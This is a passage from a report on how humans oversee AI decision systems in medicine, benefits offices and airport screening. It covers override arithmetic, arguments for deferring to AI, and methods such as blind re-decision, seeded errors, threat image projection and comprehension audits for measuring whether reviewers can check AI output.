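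In the Microsoft results, the AI's lead over the doctors was larger on the very hard cases (47 points) than on the typical ones (33 points). This also challenges the common assumption that AI should handle ordinary cases and leave the hard ones to people.

### When review makes a better system worse

If an AI is much better than its overseer, the overseer's corrections may do more harm than good. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that this will soon be true of many cognitive tasks in medicine. Medical Economics reports that their essay relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human to a superior AI significantly lowered its performance. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone or the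 best clinicians alone.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong answer removes an error, and overriding a right answer creates one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, x the share of its wrong answers that the overseer overrides, and y the share of its right answers that the overseer overrides. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)x is greater than ay, or

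x / y > a / (1 − a)

| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the overseer must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The loan officer in the earlier example is wrong 15% of the time. If the officer's errors are independent of the AI's and the officer always has the final say, the officer will override 85% of the AI's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, a ratio of about 5.7. Those overrides would improve an AI that is 80% accurate but not one that is 90% accurate. The break-even point is 85%, the officer's own accuracy.

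An officer who is less accurate than an AI system can still reduce its errors by overriding it only when very confident. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of 10,000 cases, and the officer overrides 30% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. This corrects 150 errors and creates 95, so the total falls from 500 to 445. As the AI improves, the ratio of the first override rate to the second must be higher for overrides to reduce errors, but the ratio an officer can achieve falls as the officer loses skill.

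The requirement is less strict if an objection only triggers a second opinion, because a bank can benefit from an officer whose objections are often wrong as long as someone better qualified settles them.

Real overseers seem to disagree with algorithms too readily in some cases and too rarely in others. Emanuel and colleagues point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The opposite tendency is automation bias. The same doctor could show both by rejecting good advice on familiar cases and accepting bad advice on unfamiliar ones.

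Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to this criticism with a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI interviewed each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own recommendations, which were worse than the AI's overall. This is better evidence than another set of written cases, but the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations. If many never looked, the study mainly compares doctors with AI and is weaker evidence of what happens when doctors review the AI's recommendations.

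Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to be careful with the essay's predictions, including that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Other researchers carried out the reviews it cites, so the financial interest is no reason to dismiss those.

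### The case for deference

If overriding a better system adds errors, perhaps overseers should stop using their own judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines this view under the name "AI preemptionism". On this view, when a system is reliably better than its user, its answer should replace the user's reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The main support is the track-record argument, which philosophers developed for human experts. According to this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, adding your own opinion to its verdict can only lower your chance of being right.

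*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from conditions in hospitals. Price, a law professor, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to oversee medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test these systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, as tools that could work where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of a system's output once it is in use. In the meantime, he recommends giving doctors clear and limited oversight duties, with training and support.

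One advantage of Price's proposal is that it would produce a track record for the AI itself. If a regulator tests a system only with doctors correcting it, good results might be due to the doctors, so a clinic without doctors could not rely on those results.

A track record can justify relying on a system, but it does not justify a particular decision in the sense this report uses. "The AI is right 95% of the time" supports refusal and approval equally well, depending on which the AI recommends. Someone whose only reason is the track record therefore fails the test of independent reconstructability, even if relying on the AI is sensible. When an AI is clearly better than a person and the person cannot check its answers, they may have to choose between passing the test and making the fewest errors.

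Lange rejects preemptionism because a reliable system can still overlook something its user knows. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered their reasons, and many systems give no sign of hesitation to correct that assumption. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained output is also left without any understanding of the diagnosis. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if:

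- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

These conditions are sensible and answer the track-record argument well. A system's past success is evidence about similar cases, and each condition describes a way the present case may differ. But Lange's claim that this approach maintains experts' skills is less convincing. A doctor who defers in 98 cases out of 100 gets little practice but still needs enough skill to recognise the other two.

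### Where a track record falls short

Systems can fail when conditions change. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of the disease. Toma and Yusupov describe classifiers that could fail completely on X-rays of children's wrists, because children's bones have growth plates that adults' bones lack. They also cite a review in which most radiology algorithms lost some accuracy on outside data.

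These failures are a reason not to defer blindly to AI, but they don't show that individual doctors would catch them. Most participants in the heart-sound trial did not mention the AI's decline, so the hospital, rather than each doctor, should keep the AI's track record up to date.

A high average can also hide rare but serious errors. In a test that Toma and Yusupov describe, five leading language models interpreted the same head CT scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The two conditions need fundamentally different treatment. One scan cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows why the severity of errors matters as well as their number.

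If missing an error does k times as much harm as an unnecessary override, the overseer's ratio has to exceed a / (1 − a) divided by k. For an AI that is 99% accurate, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 2 if k is 50. Human review of a very accurate system can therefore be worthwhile when an override just means another scan. But if an override delays urgent treatment, k may be less than one, in which case deferring to the AI is better unless the overseer is even better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

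People affected by a decision may also be owed reasons, however accurate the system is. Someone who loses a disability benefit and is told only that the software is right 99% of the time can't tell which fact counted against them, so they don't know what evidence to bring to an appeal. Adding a reviewer who invents a reason afterwards would not help. This reply supports using systems whose reasons people can check, or having a person decide. It is strongest in courts and public agencies, where the authority of a decision depends partly on its reasons.

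In medicine, the argument is often about what patients want. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), and he doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Wachter agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way of a better diagnosis, but thinks patients will still value the other things doctors bring to a visit. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doctors in the loop will cause deaths. The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. A doctor can examine, explain and reassure without having the power to change the AI's diagnosis, so the value of seeing a doctor doesn't settle who should make the final decision.

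### Audits, monitoring and reserved cases

Auditing random samples, as Price proposes, lets a few experts with time and up-to-date skills replace many hurried reviewers. Sampling works well for common errors. Suppose a hospital checks 200 AI decisions a month, and the AI's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The auditors would expect to find about 20 errors instead of 10. If they investigate whenever they find 16 or more, they will raise a false alarm in about 4% of normal months and have about an 86% chance of catching the doubling in the first month.

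Random audits are much worse at finding rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 contains a particular dangerous mistake, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including an example. The hospital would need to check about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance. It can improve its odds by sampling more heavily from unusual patients and high-stakes decisions, but it still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Audits also come too late for the patients whose cases are checked, unless the hospital can still reverse the decision.

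Even with sampling, the auditors need to be able to reconstruct the diagnoses independently. But fewer people need this ability, so the hospital can give them more time, better tools and regular practice. For diagnoses that even they cannot judge, they may have to wait for later evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's recovery.

Organisations can also monitor patterns that no single decision reveals. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups of patients. Developers also disclose little in advance. The Regulatory Review reports that they disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's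 data may therefore have to find out for itself whether the system works for them.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen to organise oversight around the whole life of a system, from buying it to retiring it. For a clinician's involvement to count as meaningful oversight, they require roughly the same knowledge and causal power as Sterz and colleagues do, plus enough time to assess the outputs. This programme is demanding, and Price observes that many smaller or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally and end up passing the work back to their clinicians. Sharing monitoring with other hospitals would probably suit them better.

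Payment and legal rules also favour keeping a doctor in the loop, whether or not it helps. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, American reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability are based on the assumption that a human is supervising. A hospital whose experts audited samples instead of approving each decision might catch more errors but have trouble getting paid.

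A third possibility is to reserve human decisions for cases in which people have information the system lacks. This fits Lange's conditions and the arithmetic of overriding, because new information makes an overseer likely to disagree for a good reason. The choice of cases would depend on whether they fall outside what the system has learned or been given, rather than on how hard they are for people. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases were hard for doctors but not for MAI-DxO, while a classifier can get a child's wrist wrong even when a doctor finds it easy.

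A hospital could ask doctors who override the AI to name the fact they think it lacked. Suppose the AI recommends an antibiotic, but the patient has just told the doctor about a bad reaction to a related drug, which happened abroad and isn't in the records. The doctor adds this and runs the system again, as Lange suggests. If the recommendation changes, the missing fact explains the disagreement. If it doesn't, the doctor and the AI disagree about how much the fact matters, and a specialist can review the case. The hospital also gets a list of the facts its records tend to miss. Some doctors will have justified suspicions they can't put into words, so the rule should let them ask for a second opinion without naming a fact.

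Commentators disagree about how often people will have such facts. Wachter points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less well from ordinary people's descriptions than from prepared summaries, because patients usually don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were relaying someone else's illness, and that one of them described the worst headache of a person's life as a "bad headache". They cite a study with patient actors in which expert doctors rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for physicians. But actors work from a script, and a real patient may forget a symptom or be embarrassed to type it. If AI does become better at interviewing patients, doctors will have less private information and fewer good reasons to override it.

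Reserving unusual cases for people also works only if they keep their skills. Suppose an AI is right in 99% of 9,500 ordinary cases and 70% of 500 unusual ones, making 245 errors in all. If doctors took over the unusual cases and got 80% of them right, the total would fall to 195. But if they stopped seeing ordinary cases and their accuracy on the unusual ones fell to 65%, the total would rise to 270, more than if the AI had decided everything. A hospital that divides the work this way therefore has to pay for its doctors to practice on ordinary cases, and has to keep measuring whether they are still better than the AI on the unusual ones.

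## How to measure independent reconstructability

Most organisations that use AI can easily find out how often their overseers approve or override its output and how long they take. These figures are weak evidence on their own. To learn what overseers can do without the AI, an examiner has to hide its output, plant errors in it or ask for reasons.

### Approval rates, override rates and review times

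Suppose a benefits office uses an AI that recommends approving or refusing each claim and is right 95% of the time. One officer overrides 80% of its wrong recommendations and 1% of its right ones. Another overrides every twentieth recommendation without reading it. The first officer's override rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.95%, and the second's is 5%. A manager who sees only override rates can't tell these two officers apart.

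*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates. It also advises against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

Review times can show that no real review took place. An officer who approves a 40-page file in four seconds hasn't read it. But an officer who keeps the file open for 20 minutes may not be reading it either, and if the office sets a minimum time, officers can wait until it passes and then approve the file.

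Reviewers can pay less attention even when the review rate holds steady. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. For most changes with no sign of AI use, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. The drop suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though some of the extra code may have needed less comment. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to investigate, because neither a stable figure nor a falling one proves whether reviewers understand the code.

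### Blind re-decision

In a blind re-decision, an officer decides a past case again without seeing the AI's output or the final decision. The examiner:

1. draws past cases at random, so that managers can't pick easy ones
2. removes the recommendation, the decision and any traces of them, such as highlighted passages
3. gives each file to an officer who has not seen it before, with the usual time and tools
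4. counts how often the new decision matches the old one

Suppose the benefits office does this with 200 claims and gets these results.

| | Repeat decision: approve | Repeat decision: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original decision: approve** | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| **Original decision: refuse** | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The two decisions agree in 170 cases, so raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. If both sets of decisions were 60% approvals but otherwise random, they would both be approvals in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of cases and both refusals in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

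kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here the officers achieved 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance. With 200 cases, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.58 to 0.79.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If the original and repeat decisions were each 95% approvals and agreed in 184 of 200 cases, raw agreement would be 92%, but chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa only 0.16. Each set would contain ten refusals, and only two claims would be refused in both. With so few refusals, changing one or two decisions would change kappa a lot, so the office would need a larger sample.

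Officers, like judges, differ even without AI, so the office should also have two of them decide the same files unaided. If those two also agree about 85% of the time, ordinary differences between officers could account for the 30 mismatches. The mismatches here were evenly split, with 15 approvals becoming refusals and 15 refusals becoming approvals. If 28 of the 30 had been refusals that became approvals, the examiner would suspect that the AI had been making the office harsher.

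Blind re-decision shows whether anyone in the office could have reached its decisions unaided. It doesn't show whether the decisions were right or whether the original officer read the file. An office could improve its score by training officers to imitate the AI. An officer who has noticed that the AI refuses everyone with a gap in their medical records can reproduce many of its refusals without knowing whether they are justified. The examiner can guard against this by including cases the AI is known to have got wrong.

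### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an examiner places among real ones. Suppose the benefits office takes 200 closed claims for which an appeal or a panel of specialists has settled the right answer. It shows its officers the right recommendation for 160 claims and the wrong one for 40, and asks them to approve or reject each one.

| | Officers reject | Officers approve | Total |
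|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeded error** | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Correct output** | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The officers detect 14 of the 40 seeded errors, or 35%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50% (the 95% confidence interval). The office would need roughly 350 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

The officers also reject eight of the 160 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 5%. The examiner needs this figure because an officer who rejected everything would detect every error. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates:

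d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = −0.385 − (−1.645) = 1.26

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the model behind d′, every file gives the officer some impression of how suspicious the recommendation is, and d′ estimates how far apart the average impressions of wrong and right recommendations are. An officer who cannot tell them apart scores 0, and one who rejects 84% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones scores about 2.

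This formula assumes that impressions of wrong outputs vary as much as impressions of right ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this is false for airport screening. When they told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction should not have changed the screeners' ability to recognise a weapon. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to spot than others. They recommend also reporting a related measure:

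d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

With the suggested s of 0.5, the benefits officers' d_a is 0.55. If the AI's errors vary in difficulty as weapons do, the same officers could become more suspicious, detect 51% of errors and reject 20% of correct outputs. Their d_a would still be 0.55, but d′ would drop from 1.26 to 0.86, and a manager might wrongly conclude that they had lost skill. Nobody has established the right value of s for benefit claims, so it makes sense to report both measures, along with the rates of detected errors and rejected correct outputs.

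A test with obvious errors overstates how well officers can catch them. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, shows how to make errors that are harder to spot. The researcher prepared two versions of each AI recommendation. One matched the experts' answer, and the other contained a single central teaching error but was written in an equally professional style. A panel of experts assessed how plausible and misleading each error was, and the researcher revised pairs that differed noticeably in length or tone.

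Managers can also inflate the result by warning staff when a test is coming. Even without a warning, an exercise in which 20% of outputs are wrong probably overstates the share of errors staff catch in everyday work if the AI is usually wrong only 5% of the time. Sterchi and colleagues cite several studies in which people missed more targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were rare.

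Real errors can supplement planted ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company traces defects in AI-generated work back to the review of that work and records whether a human reviewed it, how much AI helped, when the defect came to light and how serious it was. This avoids artificial errors, but it counts only defects that someone eventually finds, so a company that never looks for them will appear to do well.

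### Threat image projection in airports

Airport security routinely uses seeded errors. Screeners look at X-ray images of baggage and decide within seconds whether a bag needs a search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners get almost no feedback on whether they would spot one. Threat image projection (TIP) software therefore inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, and the software records whether they noticed the threat and tells them the result.

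Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job. According to CASRA's security research newsletter *Science Security* (2018), reports from one threat image projection data tool include the hit rate, the number of projected images and the rate of alarms on other bags. Because real threats are rare, this last rate serves as a rough false alarm rate and shows when a screener is flagging everything.

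The main weakness is that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws could score well and still miss a real gun. But screeners at work may notice fewer flaws, because the raters had just spent an hour learning what to look for, and only 14% of the images looked artificial to them in general.

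TIP also changes the behaviour it measures. One of its purposes is to make threats seem more common, because people miss more of them when they are rare. The 88% applies to screening with TIP running, and performance would probably be worse if the airport turned it off. An office that seeds errors once a year can't assume that its officers are as alert on other days.

Test results are useful only if someone collects and analyses them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some airports had not sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) the screener test results it required for 2009 to 2014. The TSA also did not systematically look for national trends in the results it had. GAO attributed the missing Threat Image Projection (TIP) results to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

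### Reasons graded by a blinded panel

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies whose staff use AI agents to write code and run research. Independent auditors select a piece of work, study it and call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice. The staff must explain how the work is designed and how it can fail, why they made the main choices, and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

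At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but they don't have to explain neural network behaviour that no one in the field understands. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding.

If a share f of an organisation's work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits when a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 when 5% would. One failure justifies a closer look, but estimating how common failures are takes a larger sample.

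Staff may cram to pass the audits. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors also look for evidence from the time of the work and judge what people understood when they approved it. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits and that the grading standards are immature.

Their auditors meet the staff in person, which lets them ask follow-up questions but may also let a confident manner influence the grade. A second panel could grade transcripts without the names. For yes/no decisions, the examiner could also reverse some decisions before asking for reasons, as in the swapped-decision test described earlier, and hide from the panel which ones. The score is then:

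share of reasons the panel accepts for genuine decisions − share it accepts for reversed decisions

If the panel accepts 80% and 70%, the officers can defend nearly anything, and the ten-point difference is weak evidence that they understand the cases. The examiner should also calculate kappa between the graders, because if they often disagree, the scores depend heavily on who graded. Lumbroso's reconstruction test, in which a reader predicts decisions from the record, depends less on how convincing the reasons sound.

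### Comparing decisions before and after the AI's output

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to count changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. The overall effect of seeing the AI's output is:

change in accuracy = (changes from wrong to right − changes from right to wrong) / number of cases

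An average can hide both kinds of change. The same review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with an AI's help. Their recommendations on whether to take a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The AI may have changed hardly any decisions, or improved many and worsened about as many. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who took the scans, so a poor scan could mislead both the person and the AI.

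Suppose that a month before the seeded-error exercise, the benefits officers had decided the same claims with the AI's output hidden. They were right on 32 (80%) of the 40 claims that later carried a seeded error. When they saw the wrong recommendations, they rejected only 14 (35%). So in at least 18 cases, the officers had reached the right answer alone and later approved the wrong one. The gap between 80% and 35% is ability they had but did not use. Memory can't explain the gap, because remembering the files would have helped them catch the errors.

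Part of the gap may be reasonable caution, because an officer who sees a usually reliable AI disagree may keep a weak objection to themselves. Suppose the officers were also right on 80% of the other 160 claims when they worked blind. Their blind answers would then have contradicted 20% of the correct recommendations, but they later rejected only 5%. This extra caution alone would lower detection from 80% to about 52% using d′, or to about 67% using d_a. Detection actually fell to 35%, so the officers had also become worse at telling which recommendations were wrong.

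In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Reviewers may do the same, so an examiner should report the gap separately for outputs that the AI presents with high confidence.

Officers who always keep their first answer would have no gap, but that isn't good oversight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight.

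Officers can also easily game the procedure by entering a careless first answer just to see the AI's. That makes them look less able than they are and shrinks the apparent gap. Comparing first answers with blind re-decisions, where no AI answer follows, would expose this.

### How the label "AI" changes a review

The way an examiner presents an output can affect the result. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that had already received five marks out of ten. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was eight, and in the other only one was, so the fair mark was two. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark of five came from a colleague or from an AI.

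When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

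Every teacher could have worked out the fair mark from the checklist, so this is clear evidence that a label can affect whether experts use an ability they have. The reason is less clear. Teachers who accepted harsh AI marks gave later answers that suggest they thought the AI more competent, but they had already chosen a mark by then. The effect is also fairly small, and teachers left much of the error in place regardless of who they thought had made it.

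A benefits office that tests its officers by planting errors in drafts labelled as a colleague's might overestimate how well they catch the AI's harsh errors. The test drafts should carry the same label as the AI's real output. The office should plant both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and score them separately.

An examiner can also vary the label to measure how much it matters. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) had 372 Danish doctors decide cases of possible urinary infection before and after seeing a test result. The result was equally accurate for everyone, but some doctors saw it labelled as an AI prediction and others as an ordinary dipstick test.

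### Setting a threshold

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound trial, suggest two standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the human alone.

The table applies both standards to the benefits officers, who detect 35% of errors, reject 5% of correct outputs and are right 80% of the time unaided. It assumes that these rates stay the same and that rejecting a recommendation reverses it.

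| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of officers and AI together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the officers alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | No | Yes |
| 80% | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 65% | Yes | No |

Either standard can be too easy. With a 95% accurate AI, officers who approved everything unread would meet the second standard, because 95% is better than 80%. With a 50% accurate AI, almost any sensible correction would meet the first. A stricter rule would require oversight to meet the first standard while the AI works normally and the second when it malfunctions. These officers would fail both parts if the AI were normally 95% accurate.

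Changing the procedure could help them pass. If each rejection went to a specialist who always decided correctly, accuracy with the 95% accurate AI would rise from 92% to about 97%, and the specialist would see 6.5% of claims.

The right threshold also depends on the overseer's purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. If the overseer only needs to take over when the AI fails, unaided accuracy matters most. If the overseer has to catch errors, they need a good detection rate. If the human and the AI together are meant to outperform either alone, the overseer must also raise few false alarms.

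The office should choose its threshold before it sees the results, and then compare that threshold with the interval. If it had required 60% detection, the officers would clearly have failed, because the interval's upper end is about 50%. If it had required 40%, the test would have been inconclusive.

### Cases without a known right answer

Blind re-decision still works when nobody can say which decision was right, as long as the examiner allows for ordinary disagreement. If specialists working without AI agree with each other only 75% of the time, the examiner can't reasonably demand 90% agreement from ordinary officers.

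The examiner can also seed errors, as long as no competent person would defend the resulting outputs. For example, the examiner could give one claimant another claimant's recommendation, or insert a reason that relies on a document missing from the file. This tests only whether officers catch blatant mistakes.

When errors are less obvious, a panel can agree on the answer, but different people should check it. In the experiment with trainee teachers, one panel reviewed both the answer key and the recommendations, so its agreement does not independently confirm that the key was right.

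### Planting errors in live work

TIP is fairly safe because the projected gun is not in the passenger's bag, so a screener who misses it puts nobody in danger. A false recommendation on a live benefit claim is riskier, because an officer who accepts the recommendation could deprive someone of income. Software would have to hold back every such claim until an officer had decided it again with the real recommendation, and someone would have to test that this safeguard worked. The claimant would still face a delay. In urgent medicine, where a doctor may act within minutes, testing doctors on old cases in a separate session is much better, even though they will know it is a test.

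Overseers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when or where, and should learn afterwards which outputs were false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known wrong cases in training, so the same cases can be used for both measurement and training.

Small samples don't reliably measure an individual's performance. If ten officers share the 40 seeded errors, each sees four, and an officer with the average detection rate of 35% has an 18% chance of missing all four. Airports can score individual screeners more reliably because TIP runs continuously. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the system displayed each threat image about 375 times a year on average. Even there, a low score leads first to retraining. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to affect the organisation's releases but never an employee's performance review,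 since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't understand.

### Why compliance is hard to test

A researcher quoted in *AI blind spot* (2026), Monash University's article about the marking experiment, says that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum explain why regulators may find this difficult to change. They see drawbacks in both obvious ways to test compliance with the EU's AI Act, checklists and experiments.

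A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without reducing any risk, and there is no natural limit to the number of items or their specificity. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they caught. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires expertise in psychology and research design. The results may not carry over from hiring to medicine, or even to the next version of the same system, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

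Some requirements lack an agreed standard to test against. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, including fair treatment, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. It is also unclear how to measure whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias. Small businesses without a compliance department may be unsure whether they are following the law and so avoid using AI. Other organisations may benefit from the vagueness because they can later present almost any arrangement as the best one possible.

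Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. This would save money, but the checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. The benefits office could tick every box and still miss 65% of seeded errors. It would be better to start with a small blind re-decision or seeded-error exercise at every high-risk deployer, then run larger studies where it reveals a problem. The office could run the small exercise with 200 closed files and a few weeks of its officers' time.
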